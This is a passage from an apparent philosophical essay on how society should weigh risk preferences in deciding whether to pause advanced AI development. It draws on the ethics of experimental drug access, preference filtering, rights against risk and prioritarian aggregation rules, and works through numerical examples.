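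This approach gives dying patients a more permissive standard without letting them become utility monsters, because it measures everyone's harm in the same units of lost health and life, not by how desperately each patient wants the drug. Since each drug treats a particular disease, a regulator can apply a limit of 25% to pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to prostate cancer. A decision about advanced AI cannot apply separate limits to Vera and Otto, since both would face the same probability of catastrophe.

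Patients may also value a gamble for its own sake. In *How Cancer Patients Value Hope* (2012), Darius Lakdawalla and colleagues asked people with melanoma, breast cancer and other solid tumours to choose between two treatments with similar average survival. One was a safe bet. The other was a "hopeful gamble", with a wider spread of results and some chance of living much longer. Seventy-seven per cent of the patients chose the gamble.

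This preference would push r higher than a count of years suggests. If Vera's utility were the square of her remaining years, her r would rise from 97.5% to 99.94%. With the value of the pause set to 1, success would be worth 1,600 to her instead of 40, although she would still gain only 19.5 years. A doctor can respect her taste for gambling when she chooses a treatment, but it's much less clear why that taste should make her count for forty times as much in a decision about other people's lives.

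Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which offered one explanation of Felix's caution, also applies to people who take medical risks but are not dying. In *Why High-Risk, Non-Expected-Utility-Maximising Gambles Can Be Rational and Beneficial* (2017), she discusses early studies of possible cures for HIV. With daily medication, many people with the virus can now expect to live almost as long as anyone else, and some of these studies seem to offer participants more risk than benefit. Buchak argues that joining can still be rational, because a person may reasonably give a small chance of the best result more weight than its probability.

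Suppose life with medication is worth 90 to a patient, a cure 100 and serious harm from the study 50. If the study has a 5% chance of curing her and a 5% chance of harming her, its expected value is 88.5, which is less than 90, so under the usual theory she should stay out. If she instead starts from the worst result and weights each step up by the square root of the probability of doing at least that well, the study is worth 50 + √0.95 × 40 + √0.05 × 10 = 91.2, and she should join.

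Buchak concludes that researchers should defer to the considered preferences of people who volunteer. Her argument works well for a study in which the volunteers bear the risk. It gives no reason to think that people who would not volunteer should accept the same gamble.

### From one patient's risk to everyone's

The case for letting dying patients take experimental drugs rests on several features of their situation, most of which are missing from the AI decision. One is informed consent. A doctor can explain what is known about a drug, and the patient can refuse it. Vera could consent in the same way to the development of advanced AI, but only for herself. Otto cannot opt out if society goes ahead, and whether others may impose the risk on him is a separate moral question.

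A second feature is that **the risk falls mainly on the patient**. Suppose an experimental drug has a 50% chance of killing Vera at once and a 50% chance of giving her 20 years. Taking it raises her expected remaining life from half a year to 10 years, and Otto loses nothing. If society goes ahead with AI at the same odds, she gains the same 9.5 years, but Otto's expected remaining life falls from 40 years to 30. In a society with one Vera and 99 Ottos, Vera gains 9.5 years and the Ottos lose 990 years in total.

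Medical rules are already stricter when a treatment endangers people other than the patient. An animal organ transplant, for example, could give the recipient a new infection that spreads to others. US Public Health Service guidelines from 2001 therefore recommend that doctors monitor recipients for the rest of their lives and that recipients never donate blood. The reason for these precautions still holds when the patient is dying and needs the organ, because the infection could still spread.

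Dying patients also benefit from an independent check on the evidence. Clement and colleagues report that only 5% of the cancer drugs that enter clinical testing win approval, so a company's early hopes for a drug are usually wrong. Even under Right to Try, a drug must first have gone through a trial in a small group of people, usually 20 to 80. Researchers can test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, but they cannot measure the risk of extinction in a small trial. Their tests give only indirect evidence about the probability of catastrophe, and expert estimates of it differ enormously.

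The lack of good evidence matters far more to Otto than to Vera. Otto would accept a 5% risk but refuse a 50% risk. Vera would go ahead in either case, so she has little personal reason to insist on a better estimate. A society that let people like her decide would be relying on those with the least reason to check the facts.

The remaining feature is that **the alternative is almost certain death**. Bostrom replies that all of us have a fatal condition, because without superintelligence everyone now alive will die within a few decades. But the time we have left makes a large difference. Vera accepts a 97.5% risk for a chance at 20 years, while someone with 40 years left would need to expect 1,600 years from a success to accept the same risk. Healthy people with hopes like Ines's might still accept a high risk, but their reason would be different from the dying patient's.

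This part of the analogy holds for Vera herself. Her acceptance of a very high risk is reasonable and deserves the same respect as in a hospital. Treating her preference as confused or reckless and leaving it out of the sum would be a mistake. But the drug rules that give her wide freedom over her own treatment give her no additional influence over a risk to people who are not ill.

### Early access to medicines designed with AI

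The reasons for allowing early access to experimental drugs apply fully to drugs that AI helps design. The patient can consent, she bears most of the risk, and the FDA can examine the results. A society could pause the development of more powerful AI and still use existing systems to look for treatments, as long as it guarded against people misusing those systems to create dangerous biological agents.

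Early access would also make a pause less bad for people like Vera. Suppose it gave her a 10% chance of a cure, and with it the same 20 years. The pause would then be worth 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 2.45 years to her instead of half a year, and her r would fall from 97.5% to 88%. With the pause set to 1, the pair's threshold would drop from 95.2% to 79%. On the life-year scale, it would drop only from 49.4% to 47%, because she already had much less influence on that scale. Otto's r would stay the same, and he would face no added risk of catastrophe.

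Permission alone would not achieve this, because the FDA already approves nearly all requests for single patients. Companies would have to agree to supply their drugs, and governments might need to pay them to produce more than their trials require. The drugs would also have to work. If only one experimental treatment in twenty would cure Vera, her r would still be 92.6%. Her chances under the pause would improve, but she would still prefer to go ahead at any risk Otto could accept.

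## Preferences about risks that fall on other people

Vera wants the AI because it could save her own life. Other people may accept or refuse the same risk mainly because of what it would mean for somebody else. A grandmother willing to risk her own last years may be unwilling to risk her grandson's whole life. If society asks everyone for their maximum acceptable risk, r, and adds up the answers, the total includes these feelings about other people, which some philosophers and economists think should be left out.

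### What a single r can contain

Someone's r can combine three different things:

- **Her stake in her own life**, meaning the years she could lose or gain.
- **Her concern for particular people**, such as a child who has decades ahead of him or a parent who is dying.
- **Her wishes about what everyone should do.** She may believe that humanity ought to build superintelligence whatever the risk, or that it must never gamble with its survival.

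Bostrom notes that a few people may want to speed up AI for glory, profit or influence. Motives like these are hard to classify because they concern the person's own life but not living longer.

We could try to separate people's stake in their own lives from their concern for others by asking about two gambles. Suppose Greta, who is 80, would accept a 30% risk of death in a private gamble, in which she alone would die or receive the AI's medicine, but only a 10% risk in a gamble that everyone shares. The difference suggests that she is worried about other people. But the private gamble does not separate the two perfectly. A father might refuse it because his death would leave his children without a parent, and Greta might not want centuries of life if everyone she knew still died at 85.

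### Why extinction may seem worse than one's own death

Growiec and Prettner offer one explanation for answers like Greta's in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025). They calculate how much a person should value next year's consumption compared with this year's if she has a yearly probability m of dying from individual causes and humanity has a yearly probability M of going extinct.

If she cares only about herself, next year counts (1 − m)(1 − M) times as much as this year. Swapping m and M doesn't change the result, because both are risks of her own death. If she instead values her descendants' consumption as much as her own, and births exactly replace deaths in her family, next year counts 1 − M times as much. Her own probability of dying, m, no longer matters because her descendants will still benefit if she dies. With an m of 2% and an M of 1%, the factor is about 0.97 for the selfish person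 and 0.99 for the one who cares about her family.

If ten relatives each take a separate 50% risk of death, the chance that the whole family dies is 1 in 1,024. If they share one gamble at the same odds, so that they all live or all die, it is 1 in 2. Each relative's own chance of dying is the same in both cases, but someone who wants the family to continue should strongly prefer the separate gambles.

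This model describes how altruistic people would discount the future, and includes no data on what risks people accept. It also has the awkward implication that people who come to believe extinction is more likely give less weight to the future, and so have less reason to pay to prevent extinction. Growiec and Prettner think people might avoid this if they were convinced that a particular measure, such as pausing dangerous AI development, would work.

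### The case for leaving some preferences out

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished between personal preferences, about a person's own goods and opportunities, and external preferences, about what other people should get. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses Dworkin's example of a law school that excludes black students. A white applicant may support the policy because it improves his own chances of a place, which is a personal preference. He may also support it because he despises black people, which is an external preference.

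Dworkin thought that a utilitarian sum should count only personal preferences, because otherwise how well a person does depends partly on how much other people like or respect her. He called this a form of double counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out external preferences undercounts the people who hold them.

Dworkin later explained that "double counting" was only a summary of his argument. His main point was that utilitarianism gives equal weight to everyone's preferences, while a Nazi wants Jews' preferences to count for less. A utilitarian who helps satisfy the Nazi's preference acts on a theory that she must consider false. Chang sees no strict contradiction here, because a utilitarian can reject a theory and still count the preferences of people who hold it. But her policy then depends on how popular various moral theories are. Chang prefers to exclude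 external preferences because they conflict with equal concern for everybody, which he takes to be the ideal behind utilitarianism.

Harsanyi, whose theorem underlies the utilitarian sum, at first wanted to exclude only antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. He argued that goodwill towards one person can never oblige us to help that person hurt someone else. If a dying man wanted the AI partly because he wanted to live and partly because he could not bear for others to outlive him, his wish to live would count in full and the other wish would get no weight. *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, a later paper by Harsanyi, excludes all external preferences from the social sum. He does not deny that people care about each other, and says that parents make sacrifices mainly for their children's happiness, not their own.

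Giving external preferences a low weight would not be enough because, as Chang points out, any positive weight would allow a large enough majority to justify persecuting a small minority. Suppose a million people have a mild wish for humanity to take the leap with AI, worth a thousandth of the distance between catastrophe and success to each of them. Together, these wishes could outweigh the entire lives of almost a thousand people.

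In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin (2010) looks for reasons to filter people's preferences that those same people could accept. One is mutual tolerance. A bold person may agree to give up his wish that everyone gamble if cautious people give up their wish that nobody does. Another is that people sometimes have preferences they would rather not have. A patient who envies healthy people may be ashamed of his envy, and leaving it out of the sum would respect his own view of it.

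Filtering can also go too far. Dworkin wanted to exclude even personal preferences that depend on moral beliefs. Chang objects that society would then have a reason to make environmentalists recycle less, because the satisfaction they get from recycling would not count. Under Chang's narrower filter, a woman's refusal of a very long life on religious grounds counts in full, and only her wish that other people not live so long is excluded.

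### How filtering changes the threshold

Suppose Greta would accept a 30% risk for herself, and her grandson, Theo, would accept 5% for himself. In a shared gamble, Greta gives her own stake a weight of one fifth and Theo's, which she values as he does, four fifths, so her r is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Range normalization gives each person's r equal weight, so the pair's threshold is the average of 10% and 5%, or 7.5%. This double counts Theo's stake, which enters through both his own r and Greta's.

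Four fifths of Greta's weight now goes to Theo's stake, so his stake has a total weight of 1.8 and hers has 0.2. The stake of a young man without a loving grandmother would have a weight of only 1. If we count only personal stakes, Greta's and Theo's have equal weight, and the threshold is the average of 30% and 5%, or 17.5%.

But this result has a serious problem, because at a risk of 12% the filtered sum favours going ahead even though both Greta and Theo want to pause. Chang accepts the Pareto principle, which says that society should not go against a preference everyone shares, and argues that it can take priority over the filter. The filter would then settle only cases in which people disagree. Greta and Theo would pause at any risk above 10%, since neither wants to go ahead at those levels.

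Filtering can have a large effect in the society of a hundred, where sixty people accept at most 1%, thirty accept 10%, and ten accept 97%. Suppose thirty of the sixty cautious people have an r of 1% only because they worry about their grandchildren, and would accept 30% for themselves. If we count only people's own stakes, the range-normalized threshold rises from 13.3% to:

(30 × 1% + 30 × 30% + 30 × 10% + 10 × 97%) / 100 = 22.0%

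Filtering can also lower the threshold. Suppose instead that the ten boldest people accept a 97% risk because they hope to save dying relatives, or because they think humanity has a duty to build superintelligence. If they would accept only a 20% risk for themselves, the threshold falls to 5.6%. The table also gives the results for the two scales that fix a different pair of outcomes.

| Whose concern for others we leave out | Catastrophe 0, success 1 | Catastrophe 0, pause 1 | Pause 0, success 1 |
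|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 13.3% | 76.6% | 1.6% |
| The thirty grandparents' | 22.0% | 77.3% | 2.9% |
| The ten boldest people's | 5.6% | 6.0% | 1.6% |
| Both groups' | 14.3% | 16.0% | 2.9% |

The largest change is on the catastrophe–pause scale, where the ten boldest people had most of the weight. If their boldness came from concern for others, filtering would end their dominance. Anyone who proposes a filter therefore needs to know why people answer as they do, and a survey that collects only r can't show this.

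The complaint about double counting also depends on society having already counted the other person once. If society surveys only adults, young grandchildren's interests can affect the sum only through their grandparents' concern, so leaving out that concern would ignore the children completely. It would be better to include them directly. If we add thirty grandchildren to the hundred and assume that each would accept a 5% risk, the filtered threshold falls from 22.0% to 18.1%.

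### Altruism in cost–benefit analysis

Economists face a similar problem when they add up what people would pay for a public project, because people may also be willing to pay for benefits to others. *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom 2006) argues that we should count only what people would pay for their own benefit, provided that altruists respect the preferences of the people they care about.

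Suppose an $80 fence around a pond would make Theo safer. He values that safety at $60, and Greta would pay $50 for him to have it. Together they value the fence at $110, which is more than it costs. But if each paid $40, Theo would be better off by only $20, and Greta could do as much for him by giving him $20 in cash. If she wants what he wants, the cash is a better use of her money, and the fence is not worth its cost.

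The answer changes if Greta cares only about Theo's safety and not about what he would do with the money. Cash is then no substitute for the fence, and both gain if they split its cost. In the early 1990s, the economist Michael Jones-Lee showed that the value of safety should fully include this kind of altruism and leave out altruism that respects all of the other person's preferences. Government agencies usually leave out both. Brady's *The Value of Human Life* criticizes them for ignoring what people would pay to reduce risks to others.

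The thirty grandparents cannot simply be deferring to their grandchildren's wishes. Suppose a grandparent would accept a 30% risk for herself and her grandchildren would accept 5%. If she gave some weight to their wishes, she would end up between 5% and 30%. An r of 1% means she wants them to be safer than they ask to be. Jones-Lee's result suggests counting this concern, while Dworkin's principle excludes it.

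If the grandchild is five, his grandmother may judge his interests better than he can, but if he is an adult who has thought about the risk, it is hard to see why her fear should count against his own choice. The economists' results apply only loosely to AI, because they concern projects whose costs people can share in money. Greta cannot compensate Theo for a pause by giving him extra years of life.

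### Whether concern for the young and the old cancels out

Concern for others may not change the total much if its effects roughly cancel, as Bostrom thinks they might. He observes that old people may want to delay superintelligence for their grandchildren's sake, but young people may want it sooner for the sake of their parents and grandparents. He also sees no clear pattern among friends, since very old people have often outlived theirs and very young people have not yet made many.

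The effects of Greta's and Theo's concern for each other can cancel exactly. If Theo also gives four fifths of his weight to Greta's stake, his r rises from 5% to 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%. Greta's is still 10%, so their average is 17.5%, the same as if each had thought only of themselves.

This requires both to care equally strongly, which Bostrom assumes without evidence. Some parents would die for their children, but the children may not be willing to do the same for them. If Theo gave Greta's stake only a fifth of his weight, his r and the pair's threshold would both be 10%. Bostrom notes that even if everyone's concern is equal, giving priority to the worse off creates a slight pull towards delay. Old people would get extra weight because they have less time left, and the people they care about are mostly younger.

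### Why filtering does not stop a dying person

None of these filters would reduce Vera's r of 97.5%. Her preference is purely personal, because she wants 20 more years of life and has no wish to harm Otto. She would take the gamble alone if she could, and the danger to him is a side effect of the one policy that could save her. In a society with one Vera and 99 Ottos, the threshold on the catastrophe–pause scale stays at 46.9% after filtering, well above the 33.3% that every Otto would accept.

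Filtering is intended to stop people from interfering in each other's lives, but it could even make Vera's influence more dangerous to others. Suppose she has children and, because of her love for them, would accept a risk of only 40%. With range normalization, she and Otto would have a threshold of 36.7%. If we filter out that love, her r goes back to 97.5% and the threshold rises to 65.4%.

Goodin distinguishes filtering the preferences that go into a social decision from filtering the decisions that come out. Dworkin proposed rights partly as a filter on decisions, because a vote cannot separate personal preferences from external ones. Goodin prefers to filter preferences, since counting a degrading preference already shows disrespect for its victims, even if rights later block the result. But Vera has no degrading preference to filter out, so protecting Otto would require limiting what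 society may do to him, whatever its reasons.

### Rights against risk

The simplest limit would be a right not to have anyone put your life at risk without your consent. It would rule out going ahead with advanced AI if some people refused the risk, however small. But it would also rule out driving a car, flying a plane over a town or running a power station, since each has some small chance of killing a bystander who never agreed to the risk. The philosophers Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff call this the problem of paralysis.

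One reply is that the right covers only risks above a certain size, such as one in a million. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a thousand separate activities that each carried a risk just under one in a million would together carry a risk of almost one in a thousand. Still, the exact threshold hardly matters for AI. A 5% risk of killing everyone is 50,000 times as high as one in a million, so a right against serious risks could forbid it and still allow ordinary driving.

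Another reply allows people to impose risks if they compensate those they endanger. A driver can pay for a broken leg, but after a catastrophe nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Society could instead pay Otto beforehand for accepting the danger, but Goodin's work on compensation gives a reason to doubt that this would be enough. He distinguishes compensation that gives someone a new means to the same ends, such as an artificial leg, from compensation that gives them a different source of satisfaction, such as a Mediterranean cruise after a bereavement. He argues that the second kind cannot justify a policy that would otherwise be wrong. Paying Otto in advance would be compensation of the second kind, because the money could not replace the life he might lose.

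The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts instead from a right not to be put at risk by others, but he allows exceptions when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Road traffic can meet this condition. A pedestrian who never drives faces some danger from cars, but she also relies on ambulances and deliveries, and other people accept risks from activities that benefit her.

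AI could meet the condition for some people. At a 5% risk, Otto's expected remaining life rises from 40 years to 0.95 × 60 = 57. At a 50% risk, it falls to 30 years, so he no longer benefits. Someone with an r of 1% does not benefit even at a 5% risk, by her own standards. If every individual has to gain from the AI itself, the risk can be no higher than the most cautious person would accept.

We could relax this requirement by letting people's gains from other risky activities make up for a loss from this one. That is reasonable for roads and factories, where someone who loses this year may do better in later exchanges, but an AI catastrophe would end all such exchanges. The system must also be fair, and Bostrom notes that the people who launch a successful AI might gain far more profit and glory than everyone else. Those people would also help decide how much risk others should bear.

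Most of these worries would go away if everyone could consent to the risk, as patients do before joining a drug trial. But no government could obtain consent from eight billion people, and young children cannot give it. Häggström's demand for a solid majority is more practical, though a majority cannot consent on behalf of the minority.

Some philosophers appeal instead to hypothetical consent, or what people would agree to if they didn't know who they would turn out to be. If people in that position wanted only to maximize their expected years of life, they would be back to using the life-year scale, where one Vera among 99 Ottos barely raises the limit above Otto's own 33.3%. But if one of the 99 were Ines, who expects 1,400 years from a success, the limit would rise to about 46%. Hypothetical consent therefore protects Otto much better from Vera than from Ines.

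Vera could also object that a pause is imposed on her without her consent and will almost certainly lead to her death. The usual reply is that her illness would kill her, whereas a failed AI project would kill Otto, and that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. This reply is convincing if society simply decides not to build the AI. It is weaker if a company is ready to build it and the government forbids this, because the government would then be blocking Vera's rescue. Even so, we would normally stop a rescuer from saving one person by a method that might kill many others. Anyone who sees no moral difference between these ways of dying has to weigh Vera's loss against Otto's, and so still needs a common scale.

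## Giving less weight to very large gains

A society that has settled on a common scale can still give each extra unit of well-being less weight the more a person already has. Prioritarians recommend this for the sake of the worse off, but it can also limit the influence of people like Ines, who expects 1,400 years of life from a success.

The method is to apply a function g to each person's well-being and then add up the results. The function has to rise, so that more well-being is always better, and it has to be concave, which means that its curve gets flatter as well-being grows. Suppose we measure well-being in years of remaining life and set g(0) = 0. For someone who expects 40 years under a pause and 1,400 after a success, the two options are equally good when (1 − p\*) × g(1,400) = g(40), so:

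p\* = 1 − g(40)/g(1,400)

With the square root, for example, 40 years count as 6.32 and 1,400 years as 37.42, so the threshold is 1 − 6.32/37.42 = 83.1%. The table compares four functions for three lengths of life after a success. The second function is the curve that Bostrom uses for a person's own utility, used here as a social weight.

| Function g(x) | 60 years | 1,400 years | 14,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
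| x (no transformation) | 33.3% | 97.1% | 99.7% |
| x^0.74 | 25.9% | 92.8% | 98.7% |
| √x | 18.4% | 83.1% | 94.7% |
| 1 − e^(−x/40) | 18.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |

The last two functions allow almost the same risk when success brings 60 years of life, but very different risks when it brings 1,400. The square root grows without limit, doubling each time a life becomes four times as long, so a long enough life can justify any risk short of 100%. The last function can never exceed 1, and 40 years already count as 0.632, so a longer life can add at most another 0.368. Whether g has an upper bound therefore matters more for limiting very large gains than small differences in how much it curves.

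Even with an upper bound on utility, the acceptable risk can still be very high if the function approaches that bound slowly. If we replace the 40 in the exponent with 400, the threshold for 1,400 years is 90.2%. As with a fixed cap on years, someone has to decide the length of life beyond which further years should barely count.

A transformation barely lowers the risk worth taking for a dying person, whose gains are small. Vera has half a year left and would have 20 years after a success. The bounded function lowers the risk above which pausing is better for her only from 97.5% to 96.8%. When she is paired with Otto, who expects 40 years under a pause and 60 after a success, the function raises her share of the weight from 25% to 34%. The pair's threshold still falls, from 49.4% to 44.9%, because Otto's extra 20 years count for less.

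### Before or after the risk is resolved

When an option is risky, a planner can apply g at either of two stages. An ex post rule applies g to each person's well-being in each possible outcome, adds up the results across people and takes the expected value of that sum. An ex ante rule applies g to each person's expected well-being and then adds up the results. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, define both rules formally and show that they assign different values to reductions in risk.

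The hundred people from earlier, sixty with an r of 1%, thirty with 10% and ten with 97%, show how much the stage matters. With range-normalized utilities, their threshold was 13.3%. If g is the square root, both rules give the pause the same value:

60√0.99 + 30√0.9 + 10√0.03 = 59.7 + 28.5 + 1.7 = 89.9

Under the ex post rule, a success is worth √1 = 1 to each person and a catastrophe is worth 0, so going ahead is worth 100(1 − p):

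100(1 − p\*) = 89.9

p\* = 10.1%

Under the ex ante rule, going ahead gives each person an expected utility of 1 − p, and the planner takes the square root of that:

100√(1 − p\*) = 89.9

1 − p\* = 0.899² = 0.808

p\* = 19.2%

The square root lowers the threshold when it is applied ex post and raises it when it is applied ex ante. Ex post, it moves the value of the pause closer to that of success for everybody. If a person rates the pause at 0.9, it now counts as 0.949, as if she accepted a risk of 5.1% instead of 10%. Ex ante, each person's own limit r stays the same, because √(1 − p) is above √(1 − r) exactly when the risk p is below r, but the weight of people's gains and losses changes. At a risk of 15%, the square root shrinks the total gain of the ten boldest people by about 9%, from 8.2 to 7.5, and the total loss of the other ninety by almost half, from 9.9 to 5.2. The bold people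 rate the pause at only 0.03, so they count as very badly off and get priority.

These effects have the same direction for any concave g, and they grow as g becomes more curved.

| Function g(x) | Ex post threshold | Ex ante threshold |
|---|---|---|
| x | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| x^0.74 | 11.9% | 15.8% |
| √x | 10.1% | 19.2% |
| log x | 0% | 32.2% |
| −1/x | 0% | 76.6% |

The last two functions fall to minus infinity at zero, so applying them ex post rules out any risk of catastrophe. Ex ante, −1/x gives 76.6%, the same as the catastrophe–pause scale, because both take the harmonic mean of people's values for the pause. Strong priority for the worse off fully restores the dominance of the ten boldest people, which range normalization had removed.

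Whether they deserve this priority depends on why they rate the pause so low. If they are dying, they really are badly off without the AI. If they are healthy people who hope to live for centuries, the ex ante rule treats their ordinary life as a terrible misfortune, even though their neighbours are content with the same life.

Adler and colleagues find a related difference in how the two rules value reductions in a person's risk of death. The ex ante rule gives a reduction more weight if the person's risk is already high. With a square root, raising one person's chance of survival from 10% to 15% counts 2.7 times as much as raising another's from 90% to 95%. The ex post rule counts both changes equally if the two people are equally wealthy.

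### Who counts as worse off

Bostrom argues that priority for the worse off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from the gamble and more to gain. He considers the objection that poor countries have younger populations, so poor people might have more years left and prefer to wait. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. The gap in average years left is smaller, but people in the poorest countries still have fewer.

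Age is harder to deal with, because there are several ways to judge who is unlucky in how long they live. Suppose under a pause Greta, who is 80, would live to 88, and her grandson Theo, who is 20, would live to 92 because medicine keeps improving. The table applies the four ways of counting that Bostrom discusses.

| What makes someone badly off | Greta | Theo | Who has priority | Effect on launch |
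|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few years remaining | 8 | 72 | Greta | Earlier |
| Few years lived so far | 80 | 20 | Theo | Later |
| A short life in total | 88 | 92 | Greta, slightly | Slightly earlier |
| Not yet having had about 70 years ("full cup") | 0 short | 50 short | Theo | Later |

Bostrom rejects counting only the years people have already lived. He imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill both at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to give the ten-year-old a stronger claim just because he has lived fewer years. Counting the total years each would live makes their claims equal.

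On that count, Bostrom expects people aged around 80 in rich countries to have the shortest lives, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and those much older have already outlived the average. Most people are under 80, so this gives the young less weight and favours an earlier launch. The pattern is less clear in poor countries, where many children die in infancy. If a breakthrough in life extension would come even without advanced AI, people who would die just before it would be especially unlucky, and giving them priority would favour an even earlier launch.

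The "full cup" view, on which life beyond about seventy adds little, supports delay most strongly. It lowers the value of success, since much of the benefit consists of later years. It also gives priority to the young, who have not yet had their seventy years, and makes a catastrophe worse for them than for the old, who have little left to lose. Bostrom distinguishes it from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, on which everyone deserves a normal lifespan. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would be 500 years, but on the full cup view the years after seventy would still add little.

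Bostrom replies that old age could be much better after a success, which is a good objection to a limit at seventy. But this does not show that giving priority to the worse off favours speed in general, because he identifies them by their prospects without the AI, as an ex ante rule does. An ex post prioritarian looks at how lives actually turn out. If she counts total years, the worst result in the example is Theo's death at 20, which happens only if the AI project fails.

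Bostrom also distinguishes priority from diminishing returns. Even if a rich person without cash needs a hundred dollars for a taxi home as much as a poor person needs the money, a prioritarian would rather give it to the poor person. Both ideas can apply to years of life, and a planner who accepts both has to reduce the weight of large gains twice. If a person's own utility is x^0.74, taking the square root of that utility lowers the ex post threshold for 1,400 years from 92.8% to 73.2%.

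### What each rule gives up

Suppose all hundred people would accept a risk of up to 10%. The ex post rule with a square root has a threshold of 5.1%, so at a risk of 7% society would pause although every member wants to go ahead. As Fleurbaey and Zuber note, a sum of concave transforms can violate the Pareto principle when that principle is applied to people's prospects.

Giving less weight to very large gains can make society more cautious than its members are. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, considers this especially hard to justify when the risk creates no inequality. A prioritarian might overrule people to protect whoever ends up worst off, but that reason doesn't apply if either everyone dies or everyone benefits equally, because nobody ends up worse off than anyone else.

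Fleurbaey does not think society must always follow a unanimous preference. Suppose a coin toss will leave either Ann or Bob with 4 units of well-being and the other with nothing, and the alternative is 2 units for each. Both may be indifferent beforehand, but only because they don't know who will lose. We know that one of them will, and that this person would object if they knew the result. The basic AI decision has no such hidden loser, so this reason for overriding a unanimous preference does not apply if everyone wants to go ahead.

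The ex ante rule respects unanimous preferences but can recommend an option that is certain to turn out worse by the rule's own standard. In Fleurbaey's example, climate change will either help the coldest regions and harm the hottest, or do the reverse. In both cases the final distribution is much worse than without climate change. But if each person is as likely to gain as to lose, expected well-being may not fall for anyone, in which case the change counts as harmless under the ex ante rule.

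An AI project could have the same structure. Suppose it is certain to kill half the population and give the other half 90 more years, and nobody knows who will be in which half. Each person's expected remaining life rises from 40 years to 45, so under the ex ante rule the planner goes ahead. But once it is known who dies, the average square root of remaining years is ½√90 = 4.74, whichever half it is, compared with √40 = 6.32 under a pause. The planner can therefore work out in advance that an adviser who shared her values and knew the result would tell her to pause. Going ahead anyway violates a principle economists call dominance.

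The ex ante rule's main attraction is that it gives weight to fair chances. In an example from the economist Peter Diamond, society can give a prize to Ann or toss a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets it. The coin toss seems fairer, but both methods end with one winner and one loser, so an ex post rule based only on the final distribution ranks them equally. Fleurbaey replies that if having had a fair chance matters, it should be counted in how well off the loser is.

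According to *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* (2015), economists have hesitated between these two approaches since Harsanyi's theorem. Fleurbaey proposes a rule that avoids both problems. For each possible outcome, the planner finds the equal level of well-being for everyone that would be as good as the outcome's unequal distribution. She then takes the expected value of these levels. If well-being is scaled by a square root, the equal level is the square of the average of everyone's square roots.

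For the hundred people, a success is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0, because everyone fares equally in each. The pause is worth 0.899² = 0.808. Going ahead with a catastrophe risk of p is worth 1 − p, so the threshold is 19.2%, the same as under the ex ante rule. If all hundred accept a 10% risk, the threshold is also 10%. The project that kills half the population is worth 4.74² = 22.5 years per person, well below the pause's 40 years.

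This rule has a drawback too, because the planner cannot evaluate a risk without knowing how well off unaffected people are, including the dead. Suppose we add a hundred ancestors to the sum, each with a fixed well-being of 0.5. The threshold for the living falls from 19.2% to 13.9%. With a thousand ancestors it is 10.7%, and as their number grows it approaches the ex post rule's 10.1%. It seems strange that the acceptable risk from AI should depend on how many dead people we include.

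Fleurbaey takes this problem seriously and proves that if society must respect the wishes of a group that shares an equal risk while everyone else's well-being is fixed, and must also obey dominance, it can only use a weighted sum with no extra priority for the worse off. He replies that it may be reasonable to worry about leaving descendants worse off than their ancestors, as people do when they discuss sustainability. Leaving out the dead would solve the problem at any one time, but the ranking of two policies could then change just because some people had died.

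### A shared risk and certain deaths

These rules also differ on whether it matters that people die together. The critic who noticed Bostrom's footnote about the fraction of people who die compared two deals. The first carries a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years, while under the second, 97% of people certainly die and the rest live for 1,400 years. The critic considered the second deal plainly horrible and the first even worse, because the second leaves survivors who could have descendants and rebuild.

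A plain sum ranks these deals equally, because the average number of years per person is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 in both. Adler and colleagues show that the ex ante rule and the simple ex post rule also rank them equally. Both rules depend only on each person's chances of living and dying, which are the same in the two deals if survivors are chosen at random. A rule that distinguishes the deals has to apply a further function to the total in each outcome. The table uses square roots throughout, and only numbers in the same row are comparable.

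| Rule | Pause | 97% chance that all die | Certain death of 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of years | 40 | 42 | 42 |
| Ex ante | 6.32 | 6.48 | 6.48 |
| Ex post | 6.32 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Fleurbaey's rule | 40 | 42 | 1.26 |
| Square root of the average years | 6.32 | 1.12 | 6.48 |

Fleurbaey's rule ranks the shared risk above the pause, and the certain deaths barely above extinction, because those deaths leave a very unequal world. The last rule, which penalizes outcomes in which many people die together (catastrophe aversion), gives the opposite ranking.

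Long before the debate about AI, Keeney (1980) proved in *Equity and Public Risk* that a preference for spreading risk equally conflicts with catastrophe aversion. Suppose one of two people faces certain death and the other is safe. Giving each an independent 50% risk would be fairer, but the number of deaths could then be zero, one or two, rather than certainly one. Anyone who judges by the number of deaths and favours the fairer arrangement must therefore like uncertainty about that number, while someone averse to catastrophes dislikes it.

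*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* points out that Keeney's proof assumes people's risks are independent, then extends it to linked risks. An AI catastrophe links everyone's risks completely, and each person's risk is 97% in both of the critic's deals. Equality of risk therefore gives no reason to choose between the deals, but equality of outcomes does. If two people each have 40 years left, Fleurbaey's rule with a square root assigns 10 years per person to a gamble that is certain to kill one of them, 15 years to two independent 50% risks of death, and 20 years to a single 50% risk that both die.

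Evidence about what people prefer is mixed and comes from studies of much smaller risks. A follow-up to Keeney's article, *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, found that most respondents were averse to catastrophes. Adler and colleagues cite later studies in which the public did not support spending more per life to prevent accidents that kill many people at once.

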